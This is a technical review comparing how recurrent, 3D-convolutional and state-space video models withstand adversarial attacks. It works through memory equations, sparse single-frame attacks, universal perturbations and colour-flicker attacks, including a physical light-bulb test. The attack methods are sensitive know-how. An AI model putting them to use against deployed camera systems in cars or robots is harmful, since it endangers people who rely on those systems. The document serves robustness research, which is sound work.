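# Recurrent and convolutional vision models under rapid motion: which resists adversarial attack better?

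## The models being compared and the attacks they face

A video classifier names the action or object in a clip, and a detector also draws a box around each object it finds. Both take a sequence of still frames as input. A convolutional model (CNN) applies the same small filters across an image. It can process each frame separately or, as a 3D CNN, apply its filters across a fixed window of frames. A recurrent model (RNN) processes the frames in order and carries a memory, called its hidden state, from one frame to the next.

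All of these models make mistakes on adversarial perturbations, which are changes to the input that an attacker chooses to cause those mistakes. Cameras on cars, drones and robots record scenes in which objects blur and jump between frames. An attacker may exploit the movement or the way a model combines the frames. Published results conflict on whether memory protects a model in that situation or gives the attacker another way to attack it.

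### From frames to an answer

*Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* (2017) listed three major differences between video models: whether the filters span one frame or several; whether the input is colour video alone or also includes optical flow, a pre-computed map of how each point moves between frames; and, where the filters span one frame, whether LSTM layers (a kind of recurrent layer) or plain aggregation connect the frames. The simplest design is a single-frame CNN whose outputs are averaged over the $T$ frames of the video:

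$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{CNN}(x_t)), \qquad \hat{p} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

Here $x_t$ is frame $t$, and softmax turns the network's scores into probabilities that add up to one. The model predicts the class with the highest average probability. Shuffling the frames doesn't change the prediction, so such a model can use motion only if it is visible within a single frame, for example as blur.

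A 3D CNN mixes neighbouring frames inside each layer. With filters three frames deep, one layer computes

$$z_t = \phi(W_{-1} * x_{t-1} + W_0 * x_t + W_1 * x_{t+1} + b)$$

where $*$ slides a filter across the image and $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, built the C3D network from eight such layers and gave it clips of 16 frames. Keeping only $W_0$ turns the layer back into a frame-by-frame CNN. In smaller test networks that version did clearly worse on UCF101, a standard set of 101 human actions, and Tran and colleagues blamed the missing motion information. A frame outside the 16-frame clip has no effect on that clip's scores.

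A vanilla RNN replaces the window with a state:

$$h_t = \phi(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t-1} + b)$$

In video work $x_t$ is usually a CNN's encoding of the frame rather than the raw pixels. Through $h_{t-1}$ the state depends on every earlier frame, at least in principle. In practice the training signal fades as it passes back through many steps, and plain RNNs have trouble learning long dependencies. The LSTM deals with this by adding a memory cell $c_t$ and gates, which are learned functions with values between 0 and 1:

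$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication element by element. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much old memory survives, the input gate $i_t$ how much new content $\tilde{c}_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ how much of the cell reaches the rest of the network. Donahue, Hendricks and colleagues (2014), in *Long-term Recurrent Convolutional Networks for Visual Recognition and Description*, placed an LSTM on top of a CNN in this way, and the combination goes by the name CNN+LSTM. The GRU is a leaner relative in which one update gate $u_t$ trades old memory against new content:

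$$h_t = (1-u_t) \odot h_{t-1} + u_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$$

*Recurrent Video Masked Autoencoders* (Zoran, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2025) keeps this equation as the core of a new video encoder and uses a transformer block to compute $\tilde{h}_t$.

State-space models, of which Mamba is the best-known family, make the memory update mostly linear. Pătrăucean, He and colleagues (2024), in *TRecViT*, used a close relative, the gated linear recurrent unit:

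$$h_t = d_t \odot h_{t-1} + k_t \odot x_t, \qquad k_t = i_t \odot \sqrt{1-d_t^2}$$

Its gates depend on the current input and not on $h_{t-1}$, so training can process all frames in parallel. The weight $k_t$ on the new frame combines an input gate $i_t$ with a term that shrinks as the decay factor $d_t$ approaches 1. The decay factor sets the length of the memory. Information shrinks to about 35% in ten steps at a constant 0.9, and in about a thousand steps at 0.999. Training on video lowered the decay factors, which shortened the memory, and the model did better once Pătrăucean and colleagues allowed starting values as low as 0.6, at which information shrinks by about the same amount in two frames. A Mamba block and a gated recurrent core both take a frame and an old state and return a new state. *Towards Data-Efficient Video Pre-training with Frozen Image Foundation Models* (2026) swapped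 one for the other inside the same system.

Unlike all of these, a video transformer typically compares the image patches of a whole clip with one another at once and has no state to carry forward. A detector that passes object queries carries a list of vectors from each frame to the next, roughly one per tracked object, so its memory represents objects rather than the whole scene.

A recurrent classifier produces a state for every frame, and a rule called the readout turns those states into one answer. The readout may use only the last state. Donahue and colleagues instead predicted a label at every frame, averaged the probabilities over a 16-frame clip, and then averaged over the clips of a video. So although their model was recurrent, its memory spanned no more frames than C3D's window.

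### What an attacker may do

*Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) defines an adversarial example for a classifier $f$ and an input $x$ as $x + z$, where $z$ is the smallest change for which $f(x+z) \neq f(x)$. Finding the smallest change exactly is often impossible for a deep network, so most experiments set a limit on the change, called a perturbation budget, and search within it. *VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026), a public test bed for attacks on video classifiers, allows white-box attacks to change each pixel value by at most 8 levels out of 255. Other studies limit the average change or the number of frames the attacker may alter. Attacks that alter only a few frames are called sparse attacks.

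The basic recipe is the gradient-sign step. The attacker computes how the model's error $c$ changes with each pixel value and moves every value by the same small amount $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x c)$$

A toy classifier of three-pixel images answers "car" when $s = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3 - 0.75$ is positive. For the input (0.50, 0.20, 0.40), the score is 0.05, so the answer is "car". An attacker lowers the first and third pixels by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.01. The score falls by 0.01 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.06, to −0.01, and the answer flips. Each pixel changed by only a hundredth of its range, but all three changes lowered the score. A cropped C3D clip holds about 600,000 pixel values, so very small steps can add up to a large change in the score. Papernot and colleagues point out that the same step works on a recurrent model,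 provided that its inputs are continuous and its error is differentiable.

This method needs the model's weights, which makes it a white-box attack. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs, or attack a substitute model and hope that the perturbation carries over. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) limited its black-box attack to 10,000 queries. If the model has a defence, an adaptive attack takes it into account while searching for a perturbation, whereas a non-adaptive attack is developed against the undefended model and then tested on the defended one. Plinskiy and colleagues warn that non-adaptive tests can make a defence look better than it is.

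Studies report the result as a fooling rate, or attack success rate, but they calculate it in different ways. Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 videos correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 35 of those. Plinskiy and colleagues divide by the number of correctly classified videos, which gives 50%. Dividing by all videos gives 35%, and counting every video the model gets wrong after the attack, including the 30 it already misclassified, gives 65%. If two architectures differ in accuracy on clean video, the choice of calculation alone can change which looks safer.

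A low fooling rate can also mean that the attack failed for technical reasons. Under gradient masking, the gradient doesn't lead the attack to a successful perturbation, even though one exists within the budget. Gated models may be prone to this because a gate close to 0 or 1 is on a nearly flat part of its curve. The gradient through it almost vanishes there, though a larger step might still shift the gate. Longer searches and gradient-free attacks help distinguish masking from real resistance.

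### Three meanings of "robust under rapid motion"

In the simplest sense, a robust model stays accurate when the camera pans or a ball flies past, with no attacker involved. In a motion attack, an adversary causes the movement or blur by shaking the camera, moving an object or adding synthetic blur to the frames. A temporal attack exploits how the model combines frames, and can succeed even when nothing in the scene moves.

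Early large-scale work on natural frame changes looked at models without any memory. Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, asked how often an image classifier that gets one video frame right also gets a neighbouring frame right:

$$R = P(f(x') = y \mid f(x) = y)$$

Here $x$ is the first frame, $x'$ is the neighbour and $y$ is the true label. They sampled 56,209 frames from YouTube-BoundingBoxes, a large collection of short clips of everyday objects. For each frame, they took five neighbours on either side at 15 frames per second, so the furthest was a third of a second away. They trained 12 CNN architectures twice each, once from scratch and once starting from weights learned on the ImageNet photo collection.

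Models that were more accurate on single frames were also more consistent across neighbouring frames. Over the 24 models, robustness to video changes correlated at 0.97 with robustness to small artificial image shifts, 0.96 with robustness to changes in colour saturation, and only 0.50 with robustness to artificial blur. Shifts and saturation changes are therefore convenient substitutes for video tests, but these correlations do not establish that displacement caused the errors.

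Gu and colleagues also compared natural changes between video frames with the limits used in adversarial research. In 10,000 pairs of frames 66 milliseconds apart, the largest change in any pixel value averaged 213 levels, while the usual adversarial limit is 16. Of the pairs on which a model failed, fewer than 0.01% lay within that limit. The measure partly explains this, because a dark edge sliding one pixel across a bright wall changes a few pixels almost completely but barely changes the picture. Even so, a test within 16 levels covers almost none of the changes that ordinary motion causes. Training methods did not close the gap either. A form of adversarial training, which teaches a model on attacked images, improved one architecture by 0.8 percentage points, and no method they tried helped all twelve architectures.

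Nobody had checked those frame pairs by eye, so some errors may have come from neighbouring frames that looked different. Shankar, Dave and colleagues raised this objection in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019). They had four reviewers discard pairs with wrong labels or with significant motion, blur or background change, about 19% of the total, then scored each model on the worst remaining frame within ten of the original. On their YouTube set, the best classifier fell from 92.9% to 84.7%. By their account, the best classifiers in the earlier study had lost only about 3% at a similar distance in time. The scores differ mainly because the earlier study averaged over neighbouring frames, while this one took the worst, which is the frame that matters to an attacker who controls the timing of a movement. Because the reviewers removed pairs with significant motion, the result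 applies to small changes and not to rapid motion.

A model that does well on one measure of robustness can do poorly on another. Shankar and colleagues also tested the network that at the time best resisted small pixel perturbations on ImageNet. On the YouTube set, its accuracy fell from 53.6% to 43.2%, while that of an ordinary ResNet-50, a standard CNN, fell from 57.0% to 43.8%. Adversarial training made the drop smaller but did not improve accuracy on the worst frames. In VCR-Bench, the transformer UniFormerV2 had the highest accuracy on clean clips, 86.7%, but attacks still succeeded against it 68.9% of the time. A single-frame CNN that averages its outputs across frames is immune to attacks that only reorder frames, yet the classifiers that Gu and colleagues tested sometimes changed their answer from one frame to the next. VCR-Bench does not show how memory affects robustness, because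 its 30 classifiers include no recurrent or state-space model.

### Does memory dilute a bad frame or preserve it?

Combining frames could make a model harder to attack. If a model averages its probabilities over 40 frames, a single altered frame can move the average for any class by at most 1/40, so the right answer's lead over a rival shrinks by at most five percentage points. Memory might offer similar protection, since the clean frames before and after an altered one also affect the state. Pavlitskaya, Polley and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Temporal Feature Networks for Object Detection*, asked whether temporal history is "an inherent defense" and found that altering only some of a detector's input frames was enough to fool it. Their detector fuses four frames by 3D convolution, so the result is evidence against relying on a fixed window for protection but does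 not test recurrent memory.

Memory could instead make a recurrent model easier to attack, because it can retain the attacker's changes along with the rest of the input. In *Sparse Adversarial Perturbations for Videos*, Wei, Zhu and Su (2018) altered one frame out of 40 and fooled a CNN+RNN classifier on 59.7% of UCF101 test videos. They found LSTMs and GRUs easier to attack than vanilla RNNs, and attributed this to the longer memory of LSTMs and GRUs. However, they did not hold the size of the change constant. The mean change per pixel they measured rose from 0.07 when they altered all 40 frames to 1.93 when they altered only one.

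Under the GRU equation, an altered frame can have either little effect or a lasting one. If the update gate $u_t$ is near zero when the frame arrives, the state barely changes. If the frame does alter the state and the gate then stays near zero, its effect persists through the clean frames that follow. Training fits the gate to ordinary video, but an attacker who has the weights can search for a frame that opens it.

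## How one altered frame changes later outputs

When an attacker alters one frame, a recurrent model passes the effect on from state to state. The frame changes the state at its own step, that state changes the next one, and so on until the model gives its answer. If $s$ is the altered frame and $t$ a later one, the chain rule of calculus gives the effect of a small change as a product:

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial x_s} = J_t\,J_{t-1}\cdots J_{s+1}\,\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial x_s}, \qquad J_j = \frac{\partial h_j}{\partial h_{j-1}}$$

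Each $J_j$ is a Jacobian, a matrix that describes how much each number in the new state changes when a number in the old state changes slightly. The last factor measures how strongly the altered frame first affects the state. In a vanilla RNN, $J_j = D_j W_h$, where the diagonal matrix $D_j$ holds the slopes of $\phi$ at step $j$.

*On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012) studies this product because the training signal travels back through the same factors. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Livi, 2025) derives it for gated models and points out that it also governs how a disturbance to the state travels forward. An attacker can therefore compute the product as in training, by unrolling the network over its frames.

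### Decay, growth and gates

When the state is a single number, the product is ordinary multiplication. A factor of 0.9 at every step leaves 1.6% of a change after 39 steps, while a factor of 1.1 makes it 41 times larger. For a vanilla RNN, Pascanu and colleagues proved that the product shrinks exponentially if $W_h$ stretches every vector by a factor of less than $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the steepest slope of $\phi$ (1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic function). Above that limit, the change may grow but doesn't have to, because the slopes on real inputs are often lower than the maximum and the change may lie in a direction that $W_h$ shrinks.

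The product of the Jacobians only describes the effect of very small changes. Without new input, a recurrent state tends to settle towards one of several resting points. Pascanu and colleagues showed that a tiny change to the state can have a large effect much later if it crosses the boundary between the regions that lead to two different resting points. If the change doesn't cross a boundary, its effect fades. An attacker who finds a state close to such a boundary can therefore do more damage than the average size of the Jacobians suggests.

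Gates add further terms. Written for the GRU, with the reset gate left out, Livi's result is

$$J_t = \mathrm{diag}(1-u_t) + \mathrm{diag}(u_t)\,\frac{\partial \tilde{h}_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} + \mathrm{diag}(\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1})\,\frac{\partial u_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

The first term is the part of the old state that the model keeps. The second is the effect of the old state on the new content. The third appears because a disturbed state also changes the gate. It is largest when the old and new content differ a lot and the gate is on the steep part of its curve.

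In an LSTM, the most direct path runs through the memory cell, where each step multiplies the old content by the forget gate:

$$\frac{\partial c_t}{\partial c_s} \approx f_t \odot f_{t-1} \odot \cdots \odot f_{s+1}$$

The equation is approximate because a changed cell also affects later gates through the hidden state. van der Westhuizen and Lasenby (2018), in *The unreasonable effectiveness of the forget gate*, calculated how common starting values affect memory. The usual setting puts the forget gate near 0.73, which leaves about 4% of the cell's content after ten steps. Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, proposed a forget gate near $1 - 1/T$ and an input gate near $1/T$ for a memory of about $T$ steps. For a sequence of 784 steps, the cells with the longest memory then start with a forget gate of 0.9987 and keep 97% of their content over 20 steps.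 Training moves the gates away from these values, and a trained LSTM usually contains both short-memory and long-memory cells. According to *Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026), later analyses under more general conditions still found that the forget gate mainly sets the time scale.

Tallec and Ollivier also found that gates help a recurrent model cope with input that slows down or stretches out, but not with events that happen too fast for the model's time steps. For example, if a ball crosses the picture between two frames, no setting of the forget gate can recover its path.

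In state-space models, an input's effect on later outputs decays by design. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2025) proved in *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* that the effect of input $s$ on output $t$ in one layer falls at least exponentially with the distance $t-s$, at a rate that depends on the largest decay factor. The proof assumes decay factors strictly between 0 and 1, which holds for Mamba and many related models.

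A 3D CNN processes a clip's frames together, whereas a recurrent model processes them in sequence. If the CNN's filters span three frames, each layer spreads the effect of an altered frame one frame further in each direction. C3D's eight convolutional layers span 17 frames even without pooling, so altering any frame in its 16-frame clip can change the clip's scores, but altering a frame outside the clip cannot. A single-frame CNN that averages its outputs over $T$ frames gives each frame's output a weight of $1/T$.

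### A worked example with forty frames

Consider a memory that holds one number and keeps 90% of it at each step:

$$h_t = 0.9\,h_{t-1} + 0.1\,x_t, \qquad h_0 = 0$$

This is the leaky recurrent network that Tallec and Ollivier analysed, without the recurrent weights and the nonlinearity. Its forgetting time is about ten frames. An attacker raises the input by 1 at frame $s$ of a 40-frame video. If the model reads its answer from the last state, the answer moves by

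$$0.1 \times 0.9^{40-s}$$

A change to the last frame has a weight of 0.1 in the last state, while a change to the first frame passes through 39 more steps and has a weight of only 0.0016. If the model averaged the frames instead, both would have a weight of 0.025. Reading the output from the last state therefore makes it four times as sensitive to the last frame as averaging would, and almost insensitive to the first.

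The order reverses if the model averages its outputs over all 40 frames. The first frame then affects every output, while the last affects only one. The weight of frame $s$ becomes

$$\frac{1}{40}\left(1 - 0.9^{41-s}\right)$$

which is about 0.025 for the first frame and 0.0025 for the last. The memory is the same as before, and only the readout has changed.

Retention can also change during the video, since gates depend on the input. Suppose the model adds the first frame to its state with weight 0.1, and retention then rises to 0.99. The first frame's weight in the last state is 0.068, about 40 times what it would be with retention constant at 0.9. If the input weight falls to 0.01 at the same time, as it does when one gate controls both, the last frame has a weight of only 0.01.

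| Model and readout | First frame | Last frame | Same change on all 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of frames | 0.025 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Memory at 0.9, last state | 0.0016 | 0.1 | 0.985 |
| Memory at 0.9, average of all outputs | 0.025 | 0.0025 | 0.778 |
| Memory rising to 0.99 after frame 1, last state | 0.068 | 0.01 | 0.392 |

The readout and the retention together determine which frames are weak points, but they offer much less protection when the attacker can alter every frame. At a constant retention of 0.9, a change held throughout the video reaches the last state at 0.985 of its full size, because the small contributions from each frame add up.

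Real networks show the same dependence on position. In *Why and when should you pool?*, Maini, Kolluru and colleagues (2020) compared readouts in LSTMs that classify text by reading it in both directions. With a readout from the end states, the gradient at words in the middle of a film review fell to the order of $10^{-6}$ early in training, though the imbalance eased later. With pooling, which combines the states of all words, the gradient was nearly the same at every position. They then added random Wikipedia sentences to the reviews at test time. Accuracy dropped sharply with the end-state readout and with average pooling, but fell less with readouts that took the maximum or a learned weighting. Average pooling gives irrelevant words the same weight as relevant ones.

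Wang and colleagues tested state-space models that classify an image from their output at the last position in the sequence. They fed the models small photographs as sequences of 1,024 pixels and added random noise to 32 of the pixels, about 3% of the sequence. Noise on the first 32 pixels lowered the accuracy of Mamba, one of these models, from 67.4% to 65.8%. The same amount of noise on the last 32 lowered it to 12.6%, close to the 10% expected from guessing. A transformer in the same test fell from 58.0% to 44.7% with noise at the start, but only to 53.5% with noise at the end. Wang and colleagues call the test an attack, but they did not optimise the noise, so an actual attacker could probably do more harm. Each sequence was also a still image, so the result shows the effect of position in a sequence, not of motion.

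### Sparse attacks on recurrent classifiers

An attacker who wants to alter as few frames as possible would look for those with a lasting effect. Wei and colleagues built their sparse attack on this idea. For a video $X$ with correct label $y$, they searched for the perturbation $E$ that solves

$$\min_E \; \lambda \lVert E \rVert_{2,1} - \log\!\big(1 - p_y(X+E)\big), \qquad \lVert E \rVert_{2,1} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert E_t \rVert_2$$

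Here $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily a larger perturbation is penalised. The second term falls as $p_y$ falls. The first term, the $l_{2,1}$ norm, adds up the size of the change in each frame, which favours changes concentrated in a few frames. For example, changes of size 3 in one frame and 4 in another give a norm of 7, while a change of size 5 in a single frame gives 5. The ordinary $l_2$ norm is 5 in both cases.

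The attack put most of the change in the early frames and almost none in the last 20. To control the number of altered frames directly, Wei and colleagues added a temporal mask $M$, which is 1 for frames the attacker may change and 0 for the rest, and replaced $E$ with $M \odot E$. In their examples with only the first eight frames altered, the model kept mislabeling the clean frames that followed. In one of the four videos they plotted, the last four frames returned to the correct label, which matches the decay expected from a product of factors below 1.

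The fooling rate was 59.7% when the attack altered one frame, 91.8% when it altered the first four of the 40 frames, and 100% when it altered the first eight. The mean change per pixel was 1.93 levels with one frame, 1.05 with four and 0.61 with eight. These averages probably cover only the altered frames. If they covered all 40, the single altered frame would have changed by about 77 levels per pixel, but Wei and colleagues describe it as looking the same as the original. Multiplying each average by the number of altered frames gives totals of 1.9, 4.2 and 4.9. The attack on one frame therefore used less than half the total change of the attack on eight, which may partly explain its lower fooling rate.

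Their claim that long memory makes a model easier to attack is based on another comparison, in which they altered the first 20 of 40 frames and used the $l_2$ norm. White-box attacks fooled the LSTM and the GRU on 100% of videos, the vanilla RNN on 95.2%, and a pooling model, which averages over frames and has no memory, on 87.3%.

The difference between the recurrent models is small. The smallest test sets that could produce the published percentages contain between 62 and 69 videos, depending on the model under attack. At that size, the vanilla RNN withstood the attack on three videos and the LSTM on none, which could easily be chance. The pooling model withstood it on eight, which is harder to attribute to chance. The white-box comparison also doesn't show whether all four models needed perturbations of the same size.

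Transfer attacks give better evidence, because every model faces the same altered videos. Perturbations that Wei and colleagues computed on the pooling model fooled that model on 87.3% of videos, the LSTM on 96.8%, the GRU on 95.2% and the vanilla RNN on 84.1%. The pooling model has no memory, so the attack cannot have been tailored to exploit one, yet it worked better on the LSTM and GRU, which have long memories. The vanilla RNN also has a memory but was fooled slightly less often than the pooling model, so memory alone did not make a model weaker. Perturbations computed on the three recurrent models fooled the pooling model on only 66.7% to 76.8% of videos.

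The choice of frames may explain much of this pattern. Wei and colleagues describe the pooling model as the same network with the recurrent layer removed, which implies that the recurrent models averaged their outputs too. When a recurrent model's outputs are averaged, early frames count most, as the 40-frame example shows. The first 20 frames supply 50% of the total weight in a plain average, 61% with a retention of 0.9, and 70% with a retention of 0.975 and an input weight of 0.025. Longer memory thus makes a model more exposed to changes in the first half of a video and less exposed to changes in the second half. The greater exposure to early changes matches the order that Wei and colleagues found, but they report no attack limited to late frames. DeepSAVA, a later sparse attack that searches for the best frame, also tended to select early frames when attacking CNN+LSTM models.

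Memory carries a perturbation forward, but the evidence that longer memory makes a model easier to attack covers only changes to early frames. A fairer test would apply a change of the same size at different points in the video and measure the length of each model's memory. *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models* (2020) estimated that length for individual LSTM units from the average value of their forget gates on test sequences, and the same measurement would work on video.

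### Weak frames in 3D CNNs

A model without recurrence can depend just as heavily on one frame. In *Just One Moment*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2021) attacked three 3D CNNs (I3D, SlowFast and ir-CSN) by altering a single frame of a 32-frame clip. They used 4,000 videos from Kinetics-400, a dataset of 400 human actions, and took 30 gradient-sign steps, changing each pixel value by at most $\epsilon$ in total. They attacked each of the 32 frame positions separately and reported the fooling rate at the most vulnerable one.

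| Model | Weakest frame | $\epsilon = 2$ | $\epsilon = 4$ | $\epsilon = 8$ | $\epsilon = 16$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I3D | 31 | 83% | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| SlowFast | 29 | 73% | 90% | 96% | 98% |
| ir-CSN | 1 | 60% | 79% | 91% | 97% |

The limit that plain averaging puts on a single frame's influence doesn't apply to these models, because they mix frames inside their layers.

In I3D and SlowFast, the weak frames were four frames apart, and Hwang and colleagues traced this spacing to the design of the networks. I3D's first layer covers five frames at a time and moves forward two frames at each step. A pooling step then halves the number of time positions again, reducing the 32 frames to eight sets of features. The first layer's filter weights for the five frames have average sizes of 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.10, so its output depends mostly on the fifth frame of each group. Together,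 the downsampling and the uneven weights put the weak points at frames 3, 7, 11 and so on up to 31.

SlowFast has two branches, one that processes all 32 frames and one that processes every fourth frame. The weak frames (1, 5, 9 and so on up to 29) are exactly those that both branches process.

The early layers of ir-CSN move forward one frame at a time, so they process every frame similarly. This removed the regular pattern, but with $\epsilon = 16$ the attack still succeeded on 75.4% of clips even at the least vulnerable position. Fooling rates rose towards both ends of the clip, which Hwang and colleagues think is due to the blank frames the network adds there as padding.

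An attacker can find the weak frame positions without the model's weights. Hwang and colleagues added random noise of up to 64 levels to single frames. This fooled the models far less often than the optimised attack, but the same frames were the most vulnerable, and 100 random clips were enough to find the weakest one. They also computed universal perturbations, which use one pattern for all videos. A single-frame pattern learned from 1,500 videos and limited to 32 levels fooled each of the three models more than 80% of the time. In a live video stream, the attacker doesn't know at which frame a clip begins, so Hwang and colleagues altered four frames in every 32, spaced so that one of them always landed on a weak position. This version fooled I3D and SlowFast, the two models they tested it on, more than 70% of the time.

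Hwang and colleagues ran Wei and colleagues' attack on the same three networks, and it fooled the networks on 68% to 81% of clips. They attributed the lower rates to its reliance on the way an LSTM carries information through time. However, they did not hold the two attacks to the same budget, and the attack still worked on most clips even though these networks have no recurrent memory.

The two studies give no sign that 3D CNNs resist single-frame attacks better. A mean change of 1.93 levels in the first of 40 frames fooled the CNN+RNN classifier on 59.7% of videos, while changes of at most 2 levels in the most vulnerable of 32 frames fooled the 3D CNNs on 60% to 83%. However, the results cannot be used to rank the architectures, because the datasets and training differed, and Hwang and colleagues attacked the most vulnerable frame, while Wei and colleagues attacked the first.

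### A colour flicker across all frames

An attacker who alters every frame does not have to search for a weak one. In *Over-the-Air Adversarial Flickering Attacks against Video Recognition Networks*, Pony, Naeh and Mannor (2021) gave each frame a uniform tint by adding the same red, green and blue offsets to all of its pixels. The tint changes only from frame to frame, so an observer may mistake it for a change in lighting. For a 90-frame clip, the attacker chooses only 270 numbers, compared with millions when every pixel can change separately.

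Pony and colleagues searched for tints that cause a wrong answer while keeping two penalties low. The thickness penalty grows with the size of the tints, and the roughness penalty grows with abrupt changes between frames:

$$D_1 = \frac{1}{3T}\lVert \delta \rVert_2^2, \qquad D_2 = \frac{1}{3T}\left\lVert \frac{\partial \delta}{\partial t} \right\rVert_2^2 + \frac{1}{3T}\left\lVert \frac{\partial^2 \delta}{\partial t^2} \right\rVert_2^2$$

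Here $\delta$ is the sequence of tints. The thickness and roughness penalties can conflict. On one video of a man juggling balls, minimising thickness gave an average tint of 2.97% of the pixel range, and minimising roughness gave 7.45%. Pony and colleagues judged the stronger but smoother flicker less noticeable.

A flicker computed separately for each video fooled I3D every time, with an average tint of 1.0% of the pixel range, or about 2.5 levels out of 255. On R(2+1)D, a network that splits each 3D filter into a spatial and a temporal part, it succeeded on 93.0% of videos with an average tint of 2.4%. A universal flicker, the same for every video, had to be much stronger. It fooled I3D on 93.0% of videos with an average tint of 15.5%, and three other 3D CNNs on 77.1% to 90.3% of videos with an average tint of about 18%.

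Tints that strong could cause mistakes without being designed to, so Pony and colleagues also tested random flickers. With tints limited to 20% of the pixel range, the designed flicker fooled I3D on 93.0% of videos, while a flicker with the same values in shuffled order fooled it on 42.0%. On R(2+1)D the rates were 79.0% and 39.0%. The shuffling mixed the colour channels as well as the frames, so part of the difference may come from colour. Still, much of the attack's strength came from how the tints were arranged, not just from their size.

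The memory in the 40-frame example would weaken a very fast flicker. If the change alternates between +1 and −1 from frame to frame, it moves the last state by only 0.05, compared with 0.985 for a constant change, because successive contributions nearly cancel. A 3D filter with positive and negative weights on neighbouring frames can respond most strongly to that alternation. A CNN+LSTM might still be vulnerable, because its CNN encodes each frame before the memory combines them, and two opposite tints need not produce opposite encodings. Pony and colleagues' roughness penalty also favours slow flickers, which such a memory would mostly let through. All the networks they attacked were 3D CNNs, so their results do not show whether a CNN+LSTM would resist the attack.

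In a physical test of the attack, a computer-controlled light bulb produced the flicker while a camera filmed a person. During the attack, I3D labelled ironing as drawing. Its output lagged both when the flicker began and when it ended, because the 90-frame window had to fill with new frames. Once the last altered frame leaves the window, the attack no longer affects a 3D CNN's output. By then, a recurrent state with a retention of 0.9 per frame would have lost practically all of the change present when the flicker stopped, but one with a retention of 0.99 would still hold about 40% of it.

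## Building attacks that respect the order of a sequence

Most of the attacks described so far start from a finished clip, so the attacker can return to any frame while improving the perturbation. This is impossible against a live camera, because the model has already processed the earlier frames and the later ones don't exist yet. If the model cuts the stream into clips, the attacker may not know where each clip begins. At 30 frames a second, the attacker also has only 33 milliseconds per frame, and according to *ROOM* (2022), attacks that refine a perturbation over many rounds are too slow for real-time systems.

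In some sequences, every altered step must also remain valid. A pixel value can change by one level and remain valid, but an attacker on text has to replace a word with another word, and a malware author who alters a program's system calls has to keep the program working.

### Unrolling the network and replacing words

Papernot and colleagues gave their attacker the weights and the whole sequence, so the attacker could unroll the network as in training. For three steps, starting from an empty state, a vanilla RNN becomes

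$$h_3 = \phi\big(W_x x_3 + W_h\,\phi(W_x x_2 + W_h\,\phi(W_x x_1 + b) + b) + b\big)$$

This is an ordinary network with one layer per time step and the same weights in every layer. The attacker can now calculate how each output $y_j$ responds to each input $x_i$:

$$J[i,j] = \frac{\partial y_j}{\partial x_i}$$

Each entry contains the product of step-by-step Jacobians from the previous section. If $i$ is later than $j$, the entry is zero because an input cannot affect an earlier output.

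When a model gives an output at every step, an attacker can use these entries to choose which inputs to alter. To change only the output at step $j$, the attacker picks an input with a large effect on that output and little effect on the others. Papernot and colleagues tried this on a small RNN with synthetic ten-step sequences, in which each output depended on the input one or two steps earlier. They changed the outputs at steps 5 and 8 mainly by altering the inputs at steps 4 and 6, but they showed only one example and gave no success rate.

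Their main experiment used an LSTM that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The model represents each word by 128 numbers, called its embedding, and its readout averages the LSTM's outputs over all words. The attack works as follows:

1. Pick a word in the review.
2. Compute whether raising each of the word's 128 numbers would raise or lower the score of the current class.
3. Search the 10,000-word dictionary for the word whose numbers differ from the original's in the directions that lower the score.
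4. Substitute that word, and repeat with another word until the class flips.

Suppose an embedding had only three numbers, the original word was (0.4, 0.1, 0.3), and the score rose with the first and third numbers and fell with the second. The replacement (0.1, 0.5, 0.2) changes all three numbers in the direction that lowers the score. The word (0.3, 0.0, 0.2) does so for only two, and the attack rejects it even though it is much closer to the original. Because the search compares only directions, nothing keeps the new word close in meaning or grammar. In one negative review, the attack replaced the opening "I" and produced "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night."

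The attack changed an average of 9.18 words per review, about 13% of the average length of 71.06 words, and made the model misclassify all 2,000 training reviews. Before the attack, the model had classified all of these reviews correctly but only 78.21% of test reviews, so it had overfitted. Papernot and colleagues gave no attack result for the test reviews. The 100% error rate therefore applies to text the model had overfitted, and fooling a model that generalises better might take more or fewer changes.

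### Altering each input as it arrives

Unrolling requires the complete sequence. Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoided it by treating the attack as a steering problem. The recurrent model updates its state by a rule $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$, and the attacker nudges each input so that the state drifts away from the correct answer. Let $V$ be a score that falls towards zero as the state approaches the region of the correct answer. The attacker raises $V$ with

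$$d_t = \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sgn}\!\left(\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla V(h_{t-1})\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the nudge. This is the gradient-sign step applied to a single update of the state. It needs only the current input and the current state, so it takes the same time at every step, however long the sequence. The attacker does need the model's weights, a running copy of its state, and the chance to alter each input before the model receives it.

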